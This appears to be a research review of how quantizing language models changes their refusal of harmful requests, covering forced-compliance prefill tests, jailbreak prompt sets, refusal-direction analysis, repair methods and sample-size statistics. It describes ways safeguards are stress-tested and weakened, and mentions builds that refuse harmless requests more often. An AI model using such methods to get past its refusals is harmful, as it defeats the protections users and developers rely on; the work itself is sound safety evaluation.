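Kaya ran two kinds of test. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued from there. A copy of the same model without its refusal direction had written these openings. In the free start, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and wrote its own opening. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build had produced each reply.

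### Many flips and no shift at 8 bits

An 8-bit build should hardly affect behaviour, so it shows how many labels change for no important reason. The table gives the results for the forced start.

| Model | Replies identical to the original's, 8 bits | Labels changed, 8 bits | Net shift in harmful replies, 8 bits | Labels changed, 4 bits | Net shift, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
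| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts was statistically significant. In a check of 100 replies from each of two models, running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text, so the rounding caused the differences. At 4 bits, 104 of Llama's labels changed, 52 in each direction.

Random sampling has a similar effect. Two sampled runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. Across the four unquantized models in *The Instability of Safety*, 18% to 28% of harmful prompts flipped at least once.

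The software that serves a model can also flip its decisions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose one option from a fixed list. Out of 2,400 decisions, restarting the server flipped between 0 and 22, and changing the engine, the batch size or one of the low-level routines flipped 6 to 16. Rounding to 8 bits flipped 21 to 51, and rounding to 4 bits flipped 84 to 139. The smallest 8-bit effect was no larger than the largest effect of a restart, while the 4-bit effects exceeded those of every other source.

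On the full set of 31,275 questions, 436 of the larger model's decisions got worse in the Q4_K_M build and 430 got better, a net loss of six correct answers. One reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested likewise flipped 2.68% of its decisions, but its loss of 0.34 points was not significant. A flipped prompt is therefore weak evidence about whether a build has become less safe. The net shift is better evidence, provided that it exceeds what an 8-bit build or a restart produces.

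### Two opposite shifts at 4 bits

By that standard, Kaya found two shifts. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 18.0% of the requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. Of the labels that changed, 68 became harmful and 33 became harmless. The increase was similar with only two forced tokens. With the generic opening "Sure, here is", the increase was 4.3 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

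Qwen's increase was 19.4 points under the hand labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge had often missed replies that began to help just before the 128-token limit cut them off. Both measures show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

Llama-3.2-3B instead complied less often with the jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, and only in the free start. Its compliance rate fell from 45.0% at 16 bits to 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 8-bit build showed no significant change. On SORRY-Bench, a different set of harmful requests, the 4-bit build's compliance rate was also lower, by 5.0 points.

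Llama's 4-bit build seems to have become more sensitive to the style of jailbreaks, not better at recognising harm. On 210 harmless requests written in that style, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusal rate for plainly worded safe requests did not change. This comparison was exploratory, and the evidence is moderate (p = 0.017, uncorrected).

Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. Its 4-bit build had complied 10.0 points more often on an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but on the 400 new prompts the increase was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3. Audits that report the most striking of many comparisons without repeating them on new prompts probably exaggerate some effects in the same way.

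General loss of ability does not explain the shifts either. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 reduced the likelihood of ordinary replies almost twice as much as the default 4-bit format did, but lowered the rate of harmful replies by only 0.7 points.

### Artificial errors of the same size

To separate size from pattern, Kaya computed the rounding error of every quantized weight matrix and added multiples of it to the original weights:

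$$E=\hat W-W,\qquad W_a=W+aE$$

Here W is the original matrix and Ŵ the rounded one. With a = 1, the weights equal those of the 4-bit build, although the software stores and runs them at 16 bits. With a = −1, every weight moves as far as it does in the 4-bit build, but in the opposite direction. Other builds use half or twice the error.

Two kinds of random error are further controls. The shuffled errors are the rounding errors randomly reassigned among the weights in each group of 64. The Gaussian errors are random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix moves as far as it does under rounding.

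| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same error, run at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The 16-bit copy of the rounded weights reproduces both shifts, so the routines that run 4-bit models did not cause them. The shifts from random errors average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, which is evidence against the idea that any error of this size pushes the model in the same direction.

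The mirrored error tests whether noise alone could be responsible. In the margin model, rounding changes the margins by an average of b, with a spread of σ. Reversing the error changes the sign of b but leaves σ the same. If only the spread mattered, the mirrored build would shift in the same direction as the real one. Writing D(a) for the shift at a given multiple, the two parts are

$$\text{reversing part}=\frac{D(1)-D(-1)}{2},\qquad \text{constant part}=\frac{D(1)+D(-1)}{2}$$

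For Qwen, the reversing part is +4.6 points and the constant part is +1.6. For Llama, they are −7.0 and −3.3. The reversing parts are clearly different from zero, so most of each shift depends on the direction of the error. Up to a third of Llama's drop might also have occurred with the opposite error.

Perplexity checks can miss changes in refusal. In Llama, the half-size error lowers the log-likelihood of ordinary replies by 0.005 per token, which raises perplexity by half a percent, but compliance with jailbreaks has already fallen by 5.8 points.

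### How unusual the real errors are

Kaya classifies both shifts as specific to rounding. The controls show that the direction of each shift depends on the particular error, but not that rounding errors as a class move refusal more than random errors do.

A small error in the weights shifts the compliance rate by roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's error times the slope of the compliance rate with respect to that weight. A random error is as likely to make this sum positive as negative, so the shifts from random errors would average zero even if each one were large. Flipping the sign of a random error would also reverse its effect, and scaling the error would scale the effect roughly in proportion. Comparing the real shift with the spread of the random shifts is more informative.

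The six random errors in Llama produce shifts with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. Qwen's real shift is nearly three standard deviations away. But Kaya built the full set of controls only for the two cases in which the real build had already shifted, so unusually large real shifts were likely. Six draws are also too few to estimate the spread well.

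Llama's refusals shift by an average of −4.8 points with shuffled errors and +2.5 points with Gaussian errors. Shuffling keeps the larger errors in the groups with larger rounding steps, whereas Gaussian noise spreads evenly over a row. The location of the errors may therefore explain part of Llama's shift, but three draws of each kind are too few to be sure.

Results from other 4-bit methods also show that the number of bits poorly predicts the effect on refusal. AWQ raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.8 points but left Llama's almost unchanged. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model's rate, even though it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, and MXFP4 lowered it by 16.0, the largest effect of any real build. In Llama, GPTQ's error partly resembles that of plain rounding (median cosine 0.32), but MXFP4's hardly does (0.07),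 so this resemblance cannot explain the size of MXFP4's effect.

All this evidence comes from three small models. The author was the only human annotator, and Llama's free start has no human labels. The judge is a 4-bit model and agreed only moderately with the hand labels (kappa 0.50 to 0.60), but Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, confirmed the direction of both shifts.

### Earlier experiments with noise

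In an earlier paper, *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared rounding with artificial errors of the same size, but they measured general ability rather than refusal. They added the errors to the weights and activations of four models and tested how well each model predicted the last word of a passage. The artificial errors did about as much damage as 8-bit rounding in BLOOM models and much more in LLaMA models. Gaussian, uniform and constant-size errors had similar effects. Errors concentrated on large values did the least harm, while errors concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance. The damage therefore depends on more than the total size of the error, even in tasks unrelated to safety.

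Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested refusal by moving the weights of four chat models in random directions and giving the models 80 AdvBench requests. Refusal stayed intact near the original weights but collapsed abruptly farther away, a pattern they call a safety basin. Their changes were up to half the size of each layer's weights, whereas Kaya's 4-bit errors were about 9% of the size of a typical matrix. AdvBench's blunt requests could also miss the moderate shifts that jailbreak prompts revealed.

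The basin is wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT (2025)* compares a model's weights before and after safety training. The model stays safe when its weights move far along the line between the two, but quickly loses its safety when they move in a harmful direction at right angles to that line. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction usually has only a small component along any particular harmful direction.

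Stronger noise erodes refusal. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) perturbed Llama-3-8B in several ways and measured how often it gave harmful replies to HarmBench requests.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 21.0% |
| Weaker weight noise | 10.43 | 14.7% |
| Stronger weight noise | 13.89 | 15.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.86 | 25.7% |
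| Activation noise | 15.90 | 25.7% |

Every disturbance increased harmful replies, but perplexity did not predict by how much. Rounding the weights alone increased them more than weight noise did, even though the noise raised perplexity several times as much. Liu and colleagues did not match the sizes of the errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their pattern.

The results are compatible with Kaya's finding that random errors have little average effect. The model in the table already refused most requests, so errors could remove many more refusals than they could add, and even the weaker weight noise raised perplexity more than 4-bit rounding did. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so its refusal rate had ample room to move in either direction. Kaya also describes an experiment by Razan and Shivam (2026) on the first token of a reply, in which real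 4-bit error flipped more decisions than a model of uniform noise predicted. The error broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model.

### A refusal direction that barely turns

If rounding damaged refusal by scrambling its internal representation, the refusal direction should turn. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

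$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed r at many layers and token positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This still worked after compression.

The cosine between the refusal directions of the original and compressed models, which is 1 when they are identical, was between 0.99 and 0.996 for the quantization methods LLM.int8() and AWQ. After pruning, which sets many weights to zero, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. The lowest values are partly due to comparing directions from different layers or token positions, because the best position moved in most of the pruned models. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the direction, but they report attack rates only for the original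 and pruned models.

Kadadekar measured the same cosine in builds that had lost refusals. It stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build and did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others. But if a missing chat format caused much of the loss in refusals, we would not expect the rounded weights to show a damaged direction.

Even when rounding is the cause, behaviour can change while the cosine stays near 1. The cosine changes only with errors at right angles to the direction. An error along the direction should affect refusal most, but it changes the length of r or the position of the activations, not the angle. For example, harmful prompts might average 10 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 2, with the model refusing above 6.

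| Effect of rounding | Harmful average | Harmless average | Threshold | Cosine | Typical harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Refused |
| All values fall by 5 | 5 | −3 | 6 | 1 | Answered |
| All values halve | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Answered |
| Later layers raise the threshold | 10 | 2 | 11 | 1 | Answered |

The second row shows why the reference point matters. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that the strength of refusal should be measured from a typical activation v₀, not from zero:

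$$\alpha=\frac{r\cdot(v-v_0)}{\|r\|^2}$$

In one recurrent language model, setting the activation's component along r to zero produced nonsense, while setting it to its average for harmless prompts produced coherent compliance. Behaviour can therefore differ greatly depending on where the activation lies along r.

A single direction may also not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* finds several distinct refusal directions. Adjusting any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses, but they produce different styles of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for more context. Rounding could therefore preserve the cosine for one direction and still change the style of refusal.

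### Projections and neurons

Kaya measured the activations' position along the refusal direction, which avoids the main weakness of the cosine. In Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, at the point where the model continues the reply, the 4-bit build's activations lay 0.80 lower than the original's, and the mirrored build's lay 0.13 higher. In Llama with a free start, the 4-bit build's activations lay 0.13 higher than the original's, and the mirrored build's lay 0.13 lower. All four differences have the sign that the changes in behaviour would suggest.

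Across builds, however, the average position of the activations predicted behaviour poorly. In Qwen, one Gaussian error lowered the activations by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered them by 0.61, but neither significantly increased harmful replies. With a free start, the default 4-bit build lowered them by 1.42 without significantly changing compliance. In Llama, the doubled error reduced compliance the most but moved the activations in the wrong direction. Over all the builds tested, the rank correlation between position and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant). The average position evidently leaves out something that affects the decision, perhaps the margins of individual prompts or changes in later layers.

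Kadadekar looked for damage in individual neurons instead. The study labelled a neuron safety-associated if its difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts was in the top 5% for its layer. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in builds that had lost refusals and in those that had not (p = 0.979), so it could not distinguish between them. The selection may also favour neurons with large activations, which would tend to have larger absolute errors whatever their role in safety.

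### What remains of the noise explanation

In the two cases that Kaya examined closely, an error and its mirror image did not have similar effects on refusal, and other errors of the same size did not usually weaken it, so simple fragility to noise does not explain these cases. Fragility to noise does describe some of the evidence well, including the many flips that cancel at 8 bits and the loss of refusals under strong noise in a model that starts out refusing nearly everything.

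The idea that rounding erases the small weight changes from safety training also fails as a general rule. If rounding erased those changes, it would weaken refusal, and the mirrored error would strengthen it. Qwen2.5-3B fits that pattern, but Llama-3.2-3B became more likely to refuse after rounding and less likely with the mirrored error.

At ordinary 4-bit precision, it is more plausible that each build's rounding error shifts many refusal margins slightly in a direction specific to that build, and that prompts near the boundary switch between refusal and compliance. The shift may be no larger than a typical random error would cause, but it is fixed once the build exists, so every user of that file gets the same shift.

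## Protecting and testing behaviours that are seldom used

The rounding error in a given build is fixed, so the developer can measure how it changes refusals and try to correct this before release. Using finer scales and keeping a few layers in 16-bit can protect refusals when the KV cache is rounded, and balanced calibration texts help rarely used experts. Other remedies change the weights before, during or after quantization.

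### Safety training that withstands noise

If narrow margins make refusals fragile, more safety training before quantization should help by widening them. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short second stage meant to make safety less sensitive to small weight changes. The second stage adds a small random change βv to the weights W, measures the training loss f, then subtracts the same change and measures again. The difference gives the update direction:

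$$g=\frac{f(W+\beta v)-f(W-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Averaged over many random changes to the weights, g follows the slope of the loss across nearby weights instead of at one point. Training therefore favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Liu and colleagues updated only the layers whose safety loss rose most under noise or rounding. This second stage took 152 seconds, after 19 minutes of ordinary training, and needed about a third as much memory. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that drew harmful replies.

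| Training | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Both stages | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the ordinary training. Rounding the weights added 10.3 points before this training and only 2.3 points after it, as expected if the training widened the margins. The second stage helped mainly when the activations were also at 4 bits. Choosing particular layers had no consistent advantage over updating every layer, which did better with only the weights at 4 bits (6.7%) but worse when the activations were at 4 bits too (14.0%).

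### Adding safety to the quantizer's objective

Most quantizers try to reproduce the original's outputs and give no special weight to safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a term that pushes the build away from the pretrained model, which has had no safety training. Their loss is

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_Q\right)_{S_1}-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_Q\right)_{S_2}$$

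where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p_chat, p_base and p_Q are the token probabilities of the chat model, the pretrained model and the build. S₁ contains the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. S₂ contains the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pretrained models. The software rescales the probabilities within each set to sum to one.

Before rounding, the software uses this loss to adjust scaling factors and rotations like those in SmoothQuant and QuaRot. This took 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 chip, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, the method the software extends. The calibration data are 128 samples of Wikipedia text, so the loss is calculated on few refusals, if any.

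A simple example shows a risk in this loss. Suppose a reply has only two possible openings, and the chat model refuses with probability 0.9 and the pretrained model with probability 0.1. With α = 0.75, the value that Wee and colleagues chose, the loss is:

| Refusal probability in the build | Divergence from chat model | Divergence from pretrained model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
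| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 | −1.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.82 | −2.72 |

The loss is lower for a build that refuses more often than the original. Wee and colleagues state that a version of the loss using all tokens and α = 1 is lowest when the build matches the chat model, but in this example that version also keeps falling as the refusal probability approaches 1. Scaling and rotation limit how far the software can overshoot, but a build made this way still needs testing on harmless requests.

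With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench under Wee and colleagues' method, compared with 57.5% under OSTQuant and 62.6% at 16 bits. The gain over OSTQuant was smaller for Llama-2-7B (0.8 points), Mistral-7B (0.7) and Qwen2-7B (0.3). Part of the larger gain for Llama-3.1-8B may come from choosing settings that suited it, because the published comparison of settings used that model and SafetyBench. SafetyBench is a weak test of refusal, since a model with its refusal direction removed scored as well as the ordinary one. Wee and colleagues report an AdvBench attack test only for Qwen2-7B, and their method did best in that test.

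*Q-realign* uses quantization to restore refusals that a model lost in fine-tuning. It fits a linear boundary between the activations for harmless and harmful requests in each layer of the original chat model. It then quantizes the fine-tuned copy to 8 bits, tuning the scaling factors and clipping limits to preserve the activations for harmless requests and push those for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the boundary. This takes up to 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

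The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with up to 20% harmful examples. The average share of harmful replies was 37.3% without a defence and 7.6% with *Q-realign*, while task accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. The undefended models stayed in floating point, so the comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary 8-bit quantization. The results still suggest that a quantizer's settings can change refusal substantially, even at 8 bits. The change presumably comes from clipping, because scaling alone leaves a layer's output unchanged.

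### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues instead leave the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. They score each weight w by

$$\overline{\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{safe}}}{\partial w}\right)^2}-\beta\;\overline{\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{general}}}{\partial w}\right)^2}$$

where the bars denote averages over 128 examples, from AdvBench for the safety loss and from ordinary instructions for the general one. A high score means that a small change in the weight affects safety more than general ability. They add a similar score for social bias, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

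This avoids retraining but uses a lot of memory. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the model averages 11.2 bits per weight, which makes it larger than an ordinary 8-bit build. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests in MultiJail.

| Model and language | 16 bits | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
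| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

Protecting weights should bring a build closer to the original, so it does not explain why Llama's safe replies in Korean rose to more than four times the original's rate. The remaining rounding error may make refusal more likely, or the evaluation may have differed. The build may also refuse harmless Korean requests more often, which the study did not measure. The study's check of general usefulness, AlpacaEval, showed little change, but its instructions are in English.

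*Q-resafe* includes a similar variant that scores each weight by its size times its gradient. At a temperature of 0.95, Llama-2-7B's attack success rate was 29.8% at 16 bits, 37.1% with 4-bit AWQ and 30.6% with the selected weights kept at 16 bits. When Al Hakim and colleagues compared the two scores on Llama-3.1-8B, each score did better on one of two sets of harmful requests.

### Repairing a finished build

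The main *Q-resafe* method trains the quantized model. The original and quantized models each reply to every prompt, and DPO treats the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to label the replies. Training changes only the 60% of weights with the highest safety scores and rounds the changes to the quantized model's format. The software recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps.

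The attack success rate on AdvBench was 1.8% for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B patched with harmless conversations, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for the builds whose quantization involved fine-tuning. The patched model's rate rose to 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Patching took 1.2 GPU-hours. Ordinary DPO on all the weights gave almost the same safety but took 3.8 to 9.6 hours, so selecting weights saves time without making the model safer. Selecting only 20% of the weights made patching less effective, with an attack success rate of 13.9%.

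### Whether the remedies carry over

A remedy can look effective because its test resembles the data used to build it. The next table compares the two.

| Method | Data used to build it | Main safety test | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CB-Safety | HarmBench | Two, with 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Wee and colleagues | Wikipedia text | SafetyBench | Five, with 7 to 13 billion |
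| *Q-realign* | Harmful and harmless requests | Part of AdvBench | Three, with 7 to 9 billion |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | AdvBench and general text | Do-Not-Answer, HEx-PHI, MultiJail | Three, with 7 to 8 billion |
| *Q-resafe* | UltraChat or examples from AdvBench | AdvBench | Two, with 7 billion |

Al Hakim and colleagues separate their test examples most widely from the examples their method uses, since their tests include other collections and other languages. *Q-resafe*'s results with UltraChat are also more convincing than those with AdvBench examples, because UltraChat contains ordinary conversations. All five methods target harmful requests or social bias. To protect another seldom-used behaviour, a developer would need examples of it for most of these methods, and a separate set to test the result.

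### Models released at low precision

Some developers now train the model in its final low-precision format. In quantization-aware training, the software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights for updates but rounds it each time the model runs. Safety training then acts on the rounded model, so rounding cannot later erase the small changes that training makes. The model may never have run on the precise weights, and developers may not publish them.

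OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss (2025) with its expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Its model card reports tests on disallowed requests and jailbreaks, but compares the results with those of OpenAI's other models, not with those of a 16-bit version. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) with 4-bit integer weights in its experts and published benchmark results at that precision. Those benchmarks mainly test reasoning, programming and search, not refusal.

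If a developer releases a model only in low precision, outsiders can convert its weights to 16 bits, but the values stay the same, so this recovers no lost information. Testers can still use the converted copy to find errors caused by the low-precision software. To judge the rounding itself, they have to set an acceptable failure rate in advance or compare the model with a different one. If someone rounds the model again, for example into a smaller GGUF build, the developer's released version becomes the baseline.

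### Comparing a build with its original

When a full-precision original exists, testers should give it and the quantized model the same prompts, with the same software, chat format and decoding settings. They should test the exact file that users will run, because a quantized model can be unsafe even when the original is safe. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) in which quantization activated harmful behaviour that had been suppressed in the full-precision model.

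*Q-resafe*'s results with AWQ show why an 8-bit build is a useful control. Across six sampling settings, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama-2's attack success rate by an average of 11.8 points, and 8-bit AWQ raised it by 10.0. Rounding error is far smaller at 8 bits, so it is unlikely to explain both increases. Something else the two builds share, perhaps the software, probably caused most of the rise. Under the setting that produced the highest 4-bit rate, 42.4%, the original model's rate was 25.1%, not the 29.8% given in the paper's text.

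Because both versions answer the same prompts, only the prompts that flip carry information about a difference. If a refusals disappear and b new ones appear, McNemar's test uses

$$z=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. For Mistral-7B with a 4-bit KV cache, 50 refusals disappeared and 44 appeared, which gives z = 0.6. In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, 68 replies became harmful and 33 became harmless, which gives z = 3.5. Treating the two versions as if they had answered separate sets of prompts would lower that z to 2.6.

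If a share f of prompts flips, detecting a net shift of δ with 80% probability takes roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,f}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. With f = 10%, a shift of 5 points requires about 310 prompts, and a shift of 2 points about 2,000. A test on AdvBench's 520 requests would usually miss a shift much smaller than 4 points.

To support a claim that two versions behave alike, testers should choose a tolerance beforehand, such as 2 points, and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the net shift lies within it. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough. With f = 10%, the check requires at least 680 prompts even if the measured shift is zero. Kadadekar acknowledges using tolerance bands without this kind of equivalence test.

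The test set should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, like those in XSTest. Otherwise a version that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Testers should count garbled replies separately and check a sample of the automatic labels by hand, without knowing which version produced each reply.

Good quality scores are not a reason to skip these protections and tests. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures across builds of six models. For every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This result doesn't support using quality scores in place of safety tests. It also doesn't prove that the models differ, because six unrelated correlations would have mixed signs about 97% of the time by chance.

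### How many prompts a rare failure requires

If a build fails with probability p on each independent prompt, it passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts without a failure | Failure rates of at least this size excluded |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
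| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.9% for 520 prompts. Close paraphrases and repeated samples of one prompt add less information than new prompts, so 520 prompts with ten replies each are not 5,200 independent trials.

These limits apply to failures on the kind of prompt tested. For the behaviour that users need in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who write 520 prompts to trigger it and see no failures can exclude a failure rate above 0.6% when the behaviour is needed. If the test prompts resemble real ones, that limit is equivalent to about six failures in ten million conversations overall. Writing the prompts saves testers from collecting about 5.2 million conversations to find 520 natural examples, but they can write prompts only for behaviours they have thought of.

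### A screen based on refusal wording

To decide which builds need a full safety test, Kadadekar proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index. Models often begin refusals with the same few words, and in this study builds that lost refusals also tended to lose that uniformity. The index combines changes in four features:

- the share of replies with the most common opening
- the rate of distinct openings
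- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly spread they are
- the average length of refusals in tokens

The software scales each change to between 0 and 1 across all the builds, weights it by how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals, and adds the results to form an index. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index marked 23 of 45 builds as low risk. The other 22 included all ten that Kadadekar had classified as dangerous or nearly so, because their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points with little or no loss of quality. The rate of distinct openings alone was enough to identify nine of the ten.

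Kadadekar then removed each build in turn, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scored the removed build. The index still found all ten. But the four features and the cutoff came from the same 45 builds, and other builds of the same model remained in the calculation. Even without these problems, with ten out of ten found, the 95% interval for the detection rate would extend down to 72%. Kadadekar describes the index as an internal screen that needs recalibration for other software and models, and nobody has validated it on outside data.

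The software mismatch in Kadadekar's comparison is also a problem, because the index may partly have detected a missing chat format when it flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Those 11 included seven of the comparison's ten dangerous builds. Among the 34 GGUF builds, the index flagged 11, of which three were dangerous.

The screen also saves little work, because running it requires the build's replies to harmful requests, and testers can count the refusals in those replies directly.
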